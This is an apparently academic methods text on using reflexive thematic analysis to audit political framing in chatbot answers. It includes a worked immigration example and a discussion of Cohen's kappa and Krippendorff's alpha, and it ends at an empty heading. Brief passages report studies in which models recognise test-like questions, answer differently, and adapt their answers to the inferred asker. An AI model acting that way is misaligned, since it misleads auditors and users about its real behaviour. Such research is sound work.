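# Reflexive thematic analysis as an audit method for political framing in language model answers

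## What is political framing, and how are model answers audited for it?

Reflexive thematic analysis is a method for finding and interpreting patterns of meaning in text. The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke developed it for qualitative research, and they treat the researcher's own judgement as a resource for the analysis. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now produce an enormous amount of political text in answer to questions about subjects such as immigration, abortion and war. Researchers have tested these systems for political bias for about four years, and most have asked which side a model takes. But an answer can also frame a question, which means that the way it describes the problem shapes how the reader sees it, even if the answer takes no side. Reflexive thematic analysis might help describe this framing because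 it was built for interpretation.

### Frames and stances

The rest of this subject relies on the definition of framing that the communication scholar Robert Entman gave in *Framing* (1993). To frame is to select certain parts of a situation and make them salient in a text, so that its audience is more likely to notice them, find meaning in them and remember them. This selection promotes a particular view of the situation and can serve four functions: defining a problem, identifying its cause, passing moral judgement and suggesting a remedy. Entman's example is the cold war frame, which American news used to present certain foreign civil wars as problems, identify communist rebels as the cause, condemn them as atheistic aggressors and recommend American support for the other side. A sentence may perform several of these functions, many sentences perform none, and a frame need not include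 all four.

De Vreese and Lecheler note in *Framing Theory* that scholars have never agreed on a definition of framing, and describe a news frame as a "central organizing idea or story line". Entman's definition has the advantage of giving an auditor four things to look for.

A text's frame depends as much on what it leaves out as on what it includes. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain; the other offered a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72 per cent. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same option as one under which 400 people would die, without mentioning the 200 who would be saved, only 22 per cent chose it.

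A stance is the side an answer takes on a question, if it takes one, and is distinct from the answer's framing. Suppose two people ask a chatbot whether their city should cap rents. The first answer opens with the shortage of homes and attributes rising rents to planning rules that have held back building. It gives the case for a cap (relief for sitting tenants) and the case against (even less building), mentions looser planning rules as an alternative, and closes by observing that reasonable people disagree. The second answer opens with families leaving the streets they grew up in and attributes rising rents to tenants' weak bargaining position. It also gives a case for a cap and a case against, mentions stronger protection from eviction as the alternative, and closes with the same line.

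Neither answer takes a side. But the shortage answer makes a cap look like a doubtful remedy before presenting any arguments, because a cap builds no housing, while the displacement answer makes it look like the obvious candidate. Readers of the shortage answer also learn to care about construction figures, and readers of the displacement answer about eviction figures.

Entman saw the same thing in journalism. Reporters can follow every rule of objective reporting and still convey one dominant frame, because a story can include scattered opposing facts without challenging that frame. In the debate before the first Gulf War, American news coverage presented two remedies, war now or sanctions now with war probably later. Politicians argued hard over that choice, and the coverage included facts supporting each side, but it barely mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. A chatbot's even-handed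 list of pros and cons can likewise stay within one frame.

There is no frameless answer to compare such texts with. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that the middle ground between left and right is itself a political position, and that even declining to take a position tends to favour the stronger side. They think neutrality is a matter of degree and still worth approximating. An auditor can therefore describe which frames recur and which are missing, but cannot measure how far a text is from having no frame. Finding a frame in a text also does not show that it influenced anyone. Entman stresses that salience depends on the reader as well as on the words, so an audit of texts alone cannot establish influence.

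### How a model answer comes about

A language model first learns to predict text by computing a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which is further training on example answers and human ratings. This stage has political effects. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, gathered 88,110 responses from eleven models and found that those with instruction tuning, a common form of post-training, generally leaned further left than those without. The change can involve more than one political dimension. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared Llama-3-8B before and after such training on a two-axis political questionnaire. Its economic score moved slightly left, from −0.62 to −0.99, while its social score moved much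 further, from −4.62 to −1.33, away from the libertarian end.

A model often receives more text than the user's question. The company running the service can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user usually does not see. Fisher and colleagues mention system prompts in which Anthropic tells its models to avoid subjective political questions. *PoliticsBench* (2026) makes too broad a claim when it says that most closed models have system prompts that prevent them from answering overtly political questions. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put well over a thousand political questions to six widely used models through a programming interface, without any system prompt, and got usable answers to more than nine in ten. An auditor who uses such an interface may therefore be examining something different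 from what the public uses in the app.

The system then writes the answer one word at a time. Suppose an answer has reached the words "The debate over rent control is mainly about", and the model gives "affordability" a probability of 45 per cent, "supply" 30 per cent and "fairness" 10 per cent. The software picks a word at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next word. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely words; at zero, it always picks the most likely one. Because each word changes the probabilities for all later ones, picking "supply" early can change the rest of the answer. The same prompt, sent twice, can therefore produce answers with different frames.

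Fisher and colleagues conclude that a model could be neutral on average and still slanted in the single answer a user receives. The wording of the question and what the user reveals about themselves also matter. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found that loaded terms and premises shift a model's stance in both free text and multiple choice.

### What readers expect of an audit

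An audit is a documented examination of a system's behaviour whose conclusions others are meant to rely on and be able to check. Those others may be a regulator, a newspaper, a school choosing software or the developer itself. They will want to know which version of the model the auditor examined, when, with what prompts and settings, and how the auditor got from the answers to a finding. They will also want some assurance that a second auditor would find much the same, and a statement of how far the finding applies beyond the answers collected.

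Research on political bias in language models has often reported its methods incompletely and tested its results too little. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the twelve papers that had by then tried a popular political questionnaire on language models. Eight left out the settings used to generate the answers, and six of those had very likely asked each question only once, with random sampling switched on. Only three of the twelve tested robustness beyond repeating the questions, for example by changing their wording or order. The paper recommends extensive robustness tests and "local rather than global claims", meaning that an auditor should describe only how a model handles a given kind of request in a given setting.

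Törnberg and Schimmel have since made the demand more specific. They argue that a score from one standard prompt combines at least three things: the model's baseline tendency, its adjustment to whoever seems to be asking, and the political balance of the questions. They want auditors to vary the asker's stated identity and report the effect on the score. Their advice concerns questionnaires, but readers could fairly ask the same of an audit based on close reading.

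### Why auditors turned to open answers

The questionnaire in that review was the Political Compass Test, a website quiz of 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose between strongly disagree, disagree, agree and strongly agree, with no neutral option. The site turns the choices into a position on two axes, economic (left to right) and social (libertarian to authoritarian).

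Ten of the twelve papers used prompts meant to make the model pick an option. Röttger and colleagues tested ten models without that pressure. Four of them, including three GPT models, gave no valid choice, and even the model that chose most often failed to do so on about a quarter of the propositions. They then read 100 of the failed answers. In 95 the model emphasised that it could not hold an opinion, in 63 it gave arguments for both sides, and in 22 it gave arguments for one side. Only six were outright refusals. This is the paper's most important result for the study of framing, because the answers the test discards as invalid are mostly two-sided prose, where a frame can influence readers without their noticing.

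Their better-known findings concern how unstable the answers are. They put each of the 62 propositions to GPT-3.5 in ten nearly identical wordings, such as asking for its "thoughts" or its "view", and got contradictory answers on 23 of them. They also asked two models to write short opinion pieces instead of answering in multiple choice. On roughly one proposition in three, the model mostly agreed in multiple choice and mostly disagreed in writing. No proposition switched the other way. This pattern looks at least as much like a tendency to agree when given a list of options as like a political outlook.

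These models date from 2023, and the argument that answers are unstable is now weaker. Sakhawat and colleagues gave three political questionnaires to seven newer models in ten wordings each. On all five axes they highlight, the identity of the model accounted for at least 90 per cent of the variation in scores and the wording for less than 2 per cent. These percentages partly reflect how much the seven models differ from one another, so they are better evidence that rewording seldom reorders the models than that any single answer is stable. Even so, answers are less unstable than they were. Researchers also disagree about how forcing a choice affects the results. Among the studies that *GYROval* (2026) collects, one found that choices became more random after corrections for option order and labels, another that cultural effects grew stronger when models were not forced to choose, and a third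 that the two formats gave fairly consistent results. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test as a consistent and tractable basis for comparing many models, but concedes that it misses the richness of open answers.

Consistent scores would be more reassuring if the test measured what its axes are named for. Faulborn and colleagues point out that its makers documented little about how they developed or piloted it, and that it includes loaded statements and irrelevant ones, such as one about astrology. Törnberg and Schimmel counted 36 propositions where agreeing is the right-wing answer and 20 where it is the left-wing one, so a respondent inclined to agree will score further to the right. Sakhawat and colleagues compared questionnaires across 26 models and found that the test's social axis had practically no correlation with another test's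 measure of authority (0.03) but a strong one with its measure of cultural progressivism (0.72). They also found that a model's questionnaire scores did not predict the errors it made when labelling the bias of news articles. A stable score is therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle a real request.

Chalkidis (2026) notes in *Templated or fully synthetic?* that closed questions with lettered options resemble the benchmarks that developers run on their models. A model that recognises a test may answer it differently from a user's question. Törnberg and Schimmel asked their models who was probably asking the questions. In 94 per cent of replies, the models answered that it was a researcher, a pollster or an academic, often citing the multiple-choice format as the clue.

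Auditors have been moving to open answers, though *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) observes that many still rely on multiple choice or agreement ratings. The largest step was *IssueBench* (2025), for which Röttger, Hinck and colleagues took 212 political issues and 3,916 templates for writing requests ("write a blog about…") from real chat logs and combined them into about 2.5 million prompts. Chalkidis has since found that even these templates are slightly unrealistic. Three human judges ranked prompts in sets of three (a real one, a templated one and one written by a language model) by how likely a real person was to have typed them, with ties allowed. Real prompts received 39 per cent of the first places, model-written ones 36 per cent and templated ones 25 per cent. On neutral requests, templates also made the model look more one-sided than freer prompts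 did, in the direction of whatever phrase filled the template's slot.

### What a stance score leaves out

Auditors usually grade each open-ended answer for stance. In *IssueBench*, a second language model sorts every answer into one of five classes, from "only pro" to "only con", or marks it as a refusal. The middle class covers neutral and ambivalent answers. It was the most common majority verdict for all eight models tested, and for GPT-4o-mini it was the majority verdict on 69 of the 212 issues. Both of the rent answers described earlier would fall into this class, and the difference between them would be lost.

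Bang and colleagues separated stance from framing in *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2024). Sakhawat and colleagues summarize the paper as showing that models may argue differently even where their positions stay the same. Decades earlier, Entman had warned content analysts not to add up positive and negative statements as if each carried equal weight, since the total can misrepresent what most readers take away.

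A finer scale would help only to a degree, because whoever builds a score has to decide beforehand what it will count. An auditor who suspects that a model treats rents as a matter of supply can write a rule to detect this and apply it to a hundred thousand answers. If the auditor hasn't thought of it, there will be no such rule, and no error will reveal that it is missing. Frames are especially hard to score this way because much of a frame consists of what an answer leaves out, and a grader has to be told which omissions to look for.

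OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) accepts that bias can lie in what an answer emphasises, excludes or implies, and scores answers on five fixed axes, including one for lopsided coverage. The company derived those axes by looking for recurring patterns in its models' responses. It describes that step in two sentences and does not say who read the responses, what they considered and dropped, or how a different reader might have grouped the patterns. Reflexive thematic analysis might provide an explicit method for this open-ended reading, which has to happen before answers can be scored.

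## What is reflexive thematic analysis, and what does it look like on model answers?

OpenAI described in two sentences the step of reading model answers and looking for recurring patterns. The psychologists who developed reflexive thematic analysis have been writing about that step since 2006. They had interviews, magazines and television programmes in mind, but anyone who has a collection of texts and doesn't yet know what to count in it can follow their procedure.

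### How the method got its name

In *Using thematic analysis in psychology* (2006), Braun and Clarke complained that few psychology researchers who read interviews for "themes" explained how they did it. Researchers would report only that several themes had "emerged" from the data, so nobody could properly judge the analysis or compare it with another one. Braun and Clarke also objected to the word "emerged" because it hides the researcher's role in noticing patterns and choosing which to keep. They set out six phases of work and a vocabulary to go with them.

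Braun and Clarke were both teaching thematic analysis when they wrote their 2006 paper and had nothing accessible to give their students, as they and Hayfield explain in *A starting point for your journey, not a map*, an interview from 2019. They expected a small readership of qualitative psychologists. By the time of the interview, the paper had more than 55,000 citations on Google Scholar, but many of the people citing it were following a different procedure. In *One size fits all?*, Braun and Clarke single out an article on emoticons by Kaye, Wall and Malone, who described their procedure as in line with the 2006 paper. Two coders in that study identified themes first and then coded the data, partly to find out how frequent each theme was, whereas in Braun and Clarke's procedure the themes come out of the coding.

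Braun and Clarke take some of the blame for the idea that themes lie in the text waiting to be found, since their 2006 paper called its third phase "searching for themes", which suggests as much. They have since renamed that phase "generating initial themes", and by 2019 they had renamed the method too. "Reflexive" refers to reflexivity, the researcher's explicit examination of how their own position and choices shape the analysis. It also distinguishes their method from others called thematic analysis. They now sort all these methods into three families: coding reliability, codebook and reflexive.

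Coding reliability researchers, such as Richard Boyatzis, want coding that does not depend on who does it. They write a codebook that gives each code a label, a definition, instructions for recognising it, exclusions and examples. Two or more people apply the codebook independently, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how far they agree. According to Braun and Clarke's *Thematic Analysis* (2022), these researchers take a kappa of 0.80 to show reliable coding. The researchers set the themes before coding starts, sometimes taking them straight from the interview questions, and the coders look for evidence of them. Most automated grading of model answers resembles this approach. In *IssueBench*, for example, predefined stance classes serve as the codebook, and a language model sorts the answers into them.

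The codebook family includes framework analysis, which researchers at Britain's National Centre for Social Research developed in the 1980s for policy work. Its users also settle most themes early and work from a structured list, but they accept that coding is interpretation and don't usually calculate agreement. They use the structure for practical reasons, because it lets a team that includes beginners divide up the material and answer set questions by a deadline.

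A reflexive analyst works without a codebook, and often alone. The analyst revises the codes as their understanding changes and finalizes the themes last. Braun and Clarke reject agreement scores because they think there is no single correct coding. In the interview by Braun and colleagues, Clarke says the best outcome would be for fewer people to use the method, because many of those who do need something else.

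### Codes, themes and domain summaries

A code is a short label for one idea in a segment of text. A theme is a pattern of shared meaning across a corpus, which analysts build from codes. Codes form a theme when the analyst can name their central organising concept, the one idea they all express in some way. Braun compares this concept to the sun, which different planets all orbit. In the University of Auckland's *Answers to frequently asked questions about thematic analysis*, Braun and Clarke write that analysts who cannot say what the concept is may not have a coherent theme. A theme can also contain subthemes, which share its concept and focus on one notable element of it, though analysts are advised to use them sparingly.

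The most common mistake is to present a domain summary as a theme. A domain summary covers everything said on one topic, without a single idea that unites it. One student called the results "bucket themes". Braun and Clarke give a published example from Senders and colleagues, who studied how patients with multiple sclerosis talk to doctors about stress and reported two themes, "facilitators" and "barriers". Those headings describe what the patients talked about. Braun and Clarke prefer a theme from Irmgard Tischner's study of weight-loss stories, "weight-loss activity as good for every woman". This heading is itself a finding because it describes an assumption behind the stories.

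Braun and Clarke decline to set a threshold for how common a pattern must be to count as a theme. When Clarke analysed how 26 television talk shows represented lesbian and gay parents, the six key themes each appeared in between 2 and 22 of the shows. They were key because of what they contributed to the research question. People who rely on audits may find this uncomfortable, since it leaves the importance of a pattern to the auditor's judgement.

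The analyst can use semantic codes, which label what a text openly says, or latent codes, which label what it assumes or implies. *Doing Reflexive Thematic Analysis* (Joy, Braun and Clarke, 2023) illustrates both with Eileen Joy's doctoral research on child protection in New Zealand. Joy used the semantic code "Māori as hard to reach" for passages that described Māori more or less in those terms. She used the latent code "brown-washing" for what she interpreted as token attempts to include Māori words and concepts. Social workers could check the semantic code against the text, but they would have to be persuaded to accept the latent one.

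Analysis can be inductive, starting from what is in the text, or deductive, reading the text through an existing theory. Most work falls somewhere between, and nobody reads without assumptions. An audit of framing is bound to be partly deductive, because the analyst uses Robert Entman's four functions of framing (problem, cause, judgement, remedy) to decide where to look, without assuming what will be there. Braun and Clarke warn that thematic analysis without a theoretical framework rarely gets beyond description, so a theory of framing helps.

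Researchers also choose between an experiential and a critical approach. Experiential researchers use language to learn what people have lived through or think. Critical researchers study how language constructs a version of the world, and they question what that version takes for granted. A chatbot has no obvious experience of immigration for an analyst to recover, so an audit will normally be critical and examine the version of immigration that the answers construct.

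### Two answers, from reading to codes

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot "Should the country admit fewer immigrants?" and wants to know how its answers explain why people disagree. The two answers below are invented, and so are the research findings in them.

> **Answer A.** Whether the country should admit fewer immigrants depends largely on how immigration affects wages and public finances. Most studies find small effects on average pay, though some find losses for workers without qualifications. Estimates of the tax balance vary. Immigrants who arrive young and find work tend to pay in more than they receive, while others are a net cost. Results also depend on the period studied. Better data on housing and local services would help settle how many people the country should admit.

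> **Answer B.** People disagree about this because several groups have a stake in it. Many citizens feel entitled to decide who joins their community, and some worry about their wages and rents. People who hope to migrate want safety, work or a life with their families. Employers say they need staff they cannot find locally. Each of these claims has some force, and how many immigrants the country should admit depends on how people weigh them.

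Neither answer takes a side, and a stance grader would probably put both in its middle category. Two answers are enough to illustrate the procedure but far too few for a real analysis. The University of Auckland guidance describes even five interviews as generally too few, and suggests six to ten for a small student project and thirty or more for a doctorate. An interview can run to thousands of words, so an auditor would need many more answers of this length than interviews, but there is no accepted way to calculate how many.

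The analyst begins with familiarisation, reading the whole corpus at least once before coding anything, then reading it again and making casual notes. On these two answers the notes might be: "Both mention wages. Nobody in A wants anything. What would change anyone's mind in B?" Braun and Clarke strongly advise against skipping this phase or reading only selected items, and note that the time it takes is one reason qualitative samples are small. An auditor with two million answers could not read them all twice, and would first have to draw a sample small enough to read.

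Coding is more systematic. The analyst works through every answer with equal attention and labels each segment that bears on the research question. At this stage Braun and Clarke recommend coding generously, because nobody yet knows what will matter, and keeping some of the surrounding text so that the context survives. A segment can have several codes. Labels should also start to repeat as the work goes on, since a thousand codes with one extract each would be no use to anyone. These are some of the codes an analyst might write on a first pass:

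| Words in the answer | Semantic code | Latent code |
|---|---|---|
| A: "depends largely on what immigration does to wages and public finances" | economic effects decide the matter | policy follows from measured effects |
| A: "some find losses for workers without qualifications" | some workers lose pay | harm as a research finding |
| A: "while others cost more" | some immigrants cost more than they pay | immigrants as entries in public accounts |
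| A: "Better data … would help to settle" | more data needed | enough data would end the dispute |
| B: "several groups have a stake in it" | several groups have a stake | disagreement comes from interests |
| B: "some worry about their wages and their rents" | citizens worry about pay and rent | harm as a grievance |
| B: "want safety, work or a life with their families" | migrants' reasons for coming | migrants as people with claims |
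| B: "Employers say they need staff" | employers short of staff | need as a claim on policy |
| B: "depends on how people weigh them" | people weigh the claims differently | no finding would settle it |

Most readers would accept the codes in the middle column, but those in the right-hand column need defending. In the passages behind the two codes about harm, both answers mention lower pay. In Answer A it is a research finding, and the workers who lose by it express no opinion. In Answer B citizens worry about their wages, and that worry is part of what gives them a say. An analyst who coded both passages as "wages" would have missed this difference.

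### From codes to themes

The analyst next generates initial themes by sorting the codes into clusters. The clusters are provisional, and Joy and colleagues suggest trying several arrangements. Joy learned this from a project coded in NVivo, a program for qualitative analysis. As the codes became finer, Joy felt overwhelmed and grouped them to regain control, but the program's hierarchy then made other connections difficult to see. After a break, Joy recoded the material by hand, using walls and large sheets of paper, and arrived at a different analysis.

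The codes from the immigration answers could form three clusters. "Economic effects" would include the codes on pay, rents, public money and staff shortages. "Missing information" would include the codes on mixed findings and the need for data, and "competing claims" would include those on stakes, grievances and weighing. "Economic effects" looks the most solid because it draws on both answers, has plenty of extracts, and matches a heading anyone would expect in a debate about immigration.

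The "economic effects" cluster fails in the fourth phase, in which the analyst develops and reviews the themes. The analyst first rereads all the extracts in a cluster to see whether they form a coherent pattern, and then rereads the whole corpus to see whether the themes represent it well. The extracts under "economic effects" all concern money, but they share no idea about it. One presents lost pay as an estimate and another as a complaint. The employers' shortage of staff is a reason for admitting people, while the tax balance could be a reason for or against. Any sentence that covers all the extracts becomes a list, such as "the answers mention wages, taxes, rents and vacancies". This is a domain summary, which would be accurate but would make the two answers look more alike than they are. The analyst therefore breaks up the cluster and moves its codes to the other two.

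Those clusters also need revision. The latent code "enough data would end the dispute" overstates Answer A, which contains two hedges: the matter depends "largely" on economic effects, and better data would "help to settle" it. The analyst weakens the code to "more knowledge would narrow the dispute". In Answer B, the employers' statement that they cannot find staff locally is a statement of fact that could be tested against vacancy figures, so it fits a little awkwardly in a cluster about claims. It can stay if the analyst records that this way of presenting the dispute does include facts, as grounds for what a group wants.

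Rereading both answers from start to finish reveals the first pattern they share. Each ends on how many immigrants the country should admit, and neither discusses who should come, on what terms, or what happens to them after they arrive. But the question had already made immigration a matter of numbers by asking whether to admit fewer people, so a theme called "immigration is a number to set" might only echo the prompt. That comes close to reporting the questions put to participants as themes, which Braun and Clarke count among the worst failures of thematic analysis. The analyst keeps the idea in the notes until it can be tested, perhaps by asking about immigration in other words.

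In the fifth phase, the analyst refines, defines and names the themes. As a check, Braun and Clarke suggest that the analyst should be able to describe each theme's scope and content in a couple of sentences.

The first finished theme is "disagreement is missing information". In answers with this theme, people differ over immigration because its effects are uncertain or uneven, and better evidence would bring them closer together. The second is "disagreement is a clash of claims". In these answers, people differ because citizens, migrants and employers want different things and each group has some grounds for what it wants, so any decision gives some claims more weight than others.

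Unlike "economic effects", both names are statements that somebody could dispute, which is a fair sign that they are more than topics. They also mention neither wages nor immigration, so the same themes might turn up in answers about nuclear power or rent control. Joy and colleagues expect a theme to cut across several topics in this way. This is useful to an auditor, because a stance score is tied to the issue it was built for and would not reveal a habit of presenting every contested question as a shortage of data.

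So far, though, each theme rests on a single answer. Braun and Clarke use a borrowed term, "anecdotalism", for treating one or two striking instances as a pattern, and presenting this example as a finding would be doing that. With a few hundred answers, the analyst would look for both themes throughout the corpus and examine especially closely any answers that combined them or fitted neither.

### Writing up, with the analyst in view

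Writing up is the last phase, although by this point the analyst should have been writing all along. The report has to do more than string quotations together. It should say what the extracts mean and why that matters, and a reader should be able to see in each extract what the analyst claims to see. A passage on the two answers might read:

> Answer A presents the dispute as a gap in knowledge, with mixed evidence as the obstacle to a decision and "better data" as the remedy. Immigrants appear as people who "pay in" or "cost", and the answer doesn't mention what they want. In Answer B, the obstacle is that several groups have reasonable but conflicting demands. The sentence "Each of these claims has some force" puts migrants on the same footing as citizens, which many citizens would not accept. The remedy is to weigh the claims, but the answer doesn't specify who should weigh them.

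The analysis in this passage relies largely on Entman's functions. The analyst finds a problem, a cause and a remedy in each answer, and also a moral judgement in a sentence of Answer B that looks like mere politeness.

The report should also tell readers who did the interpreting. Joy and colleagues recommend a reflexive journal, in which researchers question their own assumptions as they go. Joy's account includes the information that its author had once been enthusiastic about early prevention science, the field whose role in child protection Joy was studying, and had since become a critic of it. For the immigration example, an analyst's note might run like this:

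> I studied political theory, and I think people disagree about immigration mainly because they value different things. On first reading, I found Answer A evasive and Answer B fair. It took me two more readings to notice that B doesn't address whether the employers are right. I already had Entman's four functions in mind, so I was bound to find causes and remedies. A colleague who works with labour statistics looked at my codes and asked why "harm as a research finding" sounded like an accusation. I have kept the code, but I no longer mean it as an accusation.

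The colleague's question prompted the analyst to reflect on a code but left the decision about it to the analyst. Braun and Clarke welcome this kind of outside help in their University of Auckland guidance. Someone with a background in economics might well have grouped the same codes differently.

A note like this helps readers allow for the analyst's leanings, which they will want to do in a political audit, but it doesn't remove those leanings. Joy's overarching theme was that early prevention science is in effect a way of producing ideal capitalist citizens. That may be an illuminating reading of child protection policy, and the method permits it. But if an auditor reached a similar conclusion about a chatbot, anyone who disliked it would say that the politics had come from the auditor, and would quote the note as evidence.

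### Which parts of a frame the method can reach

Model answers qualify as data under the published guidance. The University of Auckland guidance says that no type of data is ideal and lists printed, online and electronic materials among the suitable ones. Braun and Clarke add magazines, talk shows and parliamentary proceedings, and Joy analysed five policy documents alongside interviews with 24 social workers. The method therefore doesn't depend on interviews. However, people produced all of these materials and meant something by them, and whether that matters is a separate problem.

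The research question fits the method too. Suitable questions in the guidance include how a social object is represented in a particular context, such as "the family" in Christmas advertising. How chatbots represent immigration, or disagreement about it, is a question of the same type.

Reflexive thematic analysis studies the content of what people say. Questions about how they say it belong to other approaches, such as conversation analysis and discursive psychology, and Braun and Clarke conceded in 2006 that a simple thematic analysis cannot support claims about language use. The distinction is not always clear, though, because in the same paper they tell analysts to ask of a finished theme why people discuss the subject in one way and not another, which is close to a definition of framing research.

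The two statements are compatible if the analyst can use wording as evidence without making it the object of study. The code "harm as a grievance" depends on the word "worry", and the analyst can cite that word to support a reading of what the answer means. A general claim that chatbots use verbs of feeling for citizens and verbs of discovery for researchers would be about language use. To support it, the auditor would have to examine the verbs systematically, which coding for meaning does not do.

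Reflexive thematic analysis can capture all four functions in Entman's definition of framing: what an answer treats as the problem, what it presents as the cause, how it judges the parties, and which remedies it mentions. These are all matters of content, even where the analyst needs latent codes to identify them.

Reflexive thematic analysis captures salience only partly. An analyst will notice when an answer makes something stand out by repeating it or giving it more space. But an answer can also use position or grammar. In the example, studies "find" things but employers only "say" they need staff, which makes the employers a little less believable. The order of the groups in Answer B, with citizens first, may also matter. A careful analyst will mention such details, but the six phases include no step for collecting them, and a reader could not tell from the finished themes whether the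 details were typical. An auditor who needs this detail can add a method designed for it. Braun and Clarke welcome combinations with discourse analysis, as long as the researcher understands what each part assumes.

Omissions are harder to code because coding attaches labels to words, and an omission has no words to label. In the immigration example, the analyst noticed that Answer A left out what migrants want, but only because Answer B mentioned it. If every answer in the corpus had been like A, coding would not have revealed the gap. The analyst missed that neither answer mentions the country's legal duties towards refugees. Analysts usually address this problem by reading outside the corpus, for example in party manifestos or newspapers with different politics, before deciding what the answers lack.

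Braun and Clarke are also wary of reading anything into an absence. The University of Auckland guidance explains why with an imaginary study of 20 men. If 12 of them express a view in an interview, the other eight may hold it too, because interviews vary in what they cover and the subject may not have come up. In a survey, by contrast, everyone gets the same questions and options.

Model answers fall somewhere in between. The auditor can ask exactly the same question every time, so no answer lacks a topic because the conversation went elsewhere. But the model isn't given a list of options, and an 80-word answer has to leave out nearly everything. One answer that didn't mention what migrants want would therefore mean little, but it would mean much more if 200 answers to the same question regularly mentioned employers' needs and never mentioned migrants' wishes. Braun and Clarke's objection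 is therefore weaker for model answers than for interviews, and auditors have good reason to look for omissions across many answers, because so much of framing consists of what is left out.

### Can it compare one model with another?

The method is less well suited to comparing models, which is the purpose of many audits. In their University of Auckland guidance, Braun and Clarke describe its focus as patterns of meaning across participants. They add that it can capture difference and divergence, but the six phases are not designed for that. The 2006 paper lists a related disadvantage, that the continuity and contradictions within any one account tend to disappear because the analyst works across the whole corpus.

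An auditor with 200 answers from each of two models could analyse each set separately and then compare the themes. Uwe Flick's "thematic coding", a related method, works along these lines, developing a thematic structure for each case and then comparing across cases. This is risky in a reflexive analysis because the analyst's codes are supposed to evolve, so the analyst will read the second set differently from the first. A theme that appears only in the second set may reflect a real difference between the models or an idea the analyst hadn't yet had while reading the first. Recoding the first set would help, and the method encourages it, but it roughly doubles the reading.

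In the other design, the auditor pools all 400 answers, develops themes across them, and only then checks which model produced which extracts. Because the same person reads both models' answers with the same ideas in mind, some useful comparisons are possible. For example, the auditor could report that both models present disagreement as missing information, but that one does so even on questions where its own answer has just described a conflict of values. Extracts can show this difference, but the auditor would need to count instances to claim that one model presents disagreement this way more often than the other.

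The codebook family has better tools for systematic comparison. In framework analysis, the researcher draws up a grid with cases as rows and themes as columns, then fills in every cell. With models as the cases, each row would show how one model handled every theme, and any empty cell would be visible. "Economic effects", which failed as a theme, would make a good column because an auditor may well want to compare what each model said about wages and taxes.

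An auditor could develop the themes reflexively and then move them into a grid. But the themes have to stay fixed while the grid is filled in, and a reflexive analyst should be ready to change them until the end. Braun and Clarke would allow this combination, but they ask researchers to say which kind of thematic analysis they are doing at each point and to justify the mixture. Readers of the audit need to know this too, because a theme that was still open to revision when the analyst read the last answer has been tested differently from one that was fixed before the comparison began.

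## Why does the method reject inter-coder reliability, and does the argument hold?

Researchers who code text often report an agreement score as evidence that a second analyst would reach similar findings. Braun and Clarke reject these scores, and their argument succeeds against the claim that agreement proves a coding accurate. But an audit that compares models relies on a more modest claim, and their argument is much weaker against it.

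### What an agreement score measures

Suppose two coders read the same 100 model answers and decide whether the code "more knowledge would narrow the dispute" applies to each. Both apply it to 40 answers, and neither applies it to 30. The first coder alone applies it to 20, and the second alone applies it to the remaining 10. They therefore agree on 70 of the 100 answers, a raw agreement of 70 per cent.

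Some of this agreement would occur even if the coders never read the answers. The first coder uses the code on 60 answers and the second on 50. If they handed it out at random at those rates, both would apply it to 30 per cent of the answers (0.6 × 0.5) and both would withhold it from 20 per cent (0.4 × 0.5), so they would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

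Here kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.40. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

The correction matters most for rare codes. Suppose that, in a set of 100 answers, both coders apply the code "mentions legal duties towards refugees" to 2, neither applies it to 90, and each applies it alone to 4. Raw agreement is 92 per cent. But each coder uses the code on only 6 answers, so chance agreement is about 0.887 (0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94), and kappa is only about 0.29. The coders agree mostly on where the code is absent, and they agree on only two of the ten answers to which at least one of them applied it. Audits of framing are likely to need codes like this, because a frame that few answers use may still be worth reporting.

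The communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff defines Krippendorff's alpha in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (2011) as one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It allows for any number of coders, missing codes and ranked scales. In both examples above, alpha is almost the same as kappa, but the two diverge when coders disagree in a consistent direction. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object that such disagreement raises kappa. In the first example, the coders disagreed on 30 answers. If those disagreements split 15 each way, kappa is 0.39. If only the first coder applied the code in all 30, kappa rises to 0.44, even though that coder clearly has a lower threshold for applying it. Alpha is 0.40 in both cases.

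The score also depends on how much each disagreement counts. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people rated whether 40 newspaper articles about an election made the challenger look like a sure loser, somewhat competitive, competitive or a likely winner. Alpha was 0.76 when ratings closer together on this scale counted as smaller disagreements, and 0.48 when every mismatch counted the same.

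Inter-coder reliability has no natural pass mark. McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019), in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, quote Krippendorff's advice that researchers customarily require an alpha of at least 0.80, with 0.667 as the lowest conceivable limit for tentative conclusions. They also discuss Landis and Koch's more lenient 1977 scale, which had some 46,000 citations and under which a kappa of 0.40 is "fair". Landis and Koch described their divisions as "clearly arbitrary".

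None of these statistics compares the coders with a correct answer. In a guide for users of ATLAS.ti, a program for qualitative analysis, Krippendorff distinguishes stability (whether one coder is consistent over time), replicability (whether different coders agree), and accuracy (whether the coding matches a trusted standard). Replicability is stronger evidence than stability but weaker than accuracy. Krippendorff recommends it because trusted standards for coding text hardly ever exist.

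### Braun and Clarke's argument

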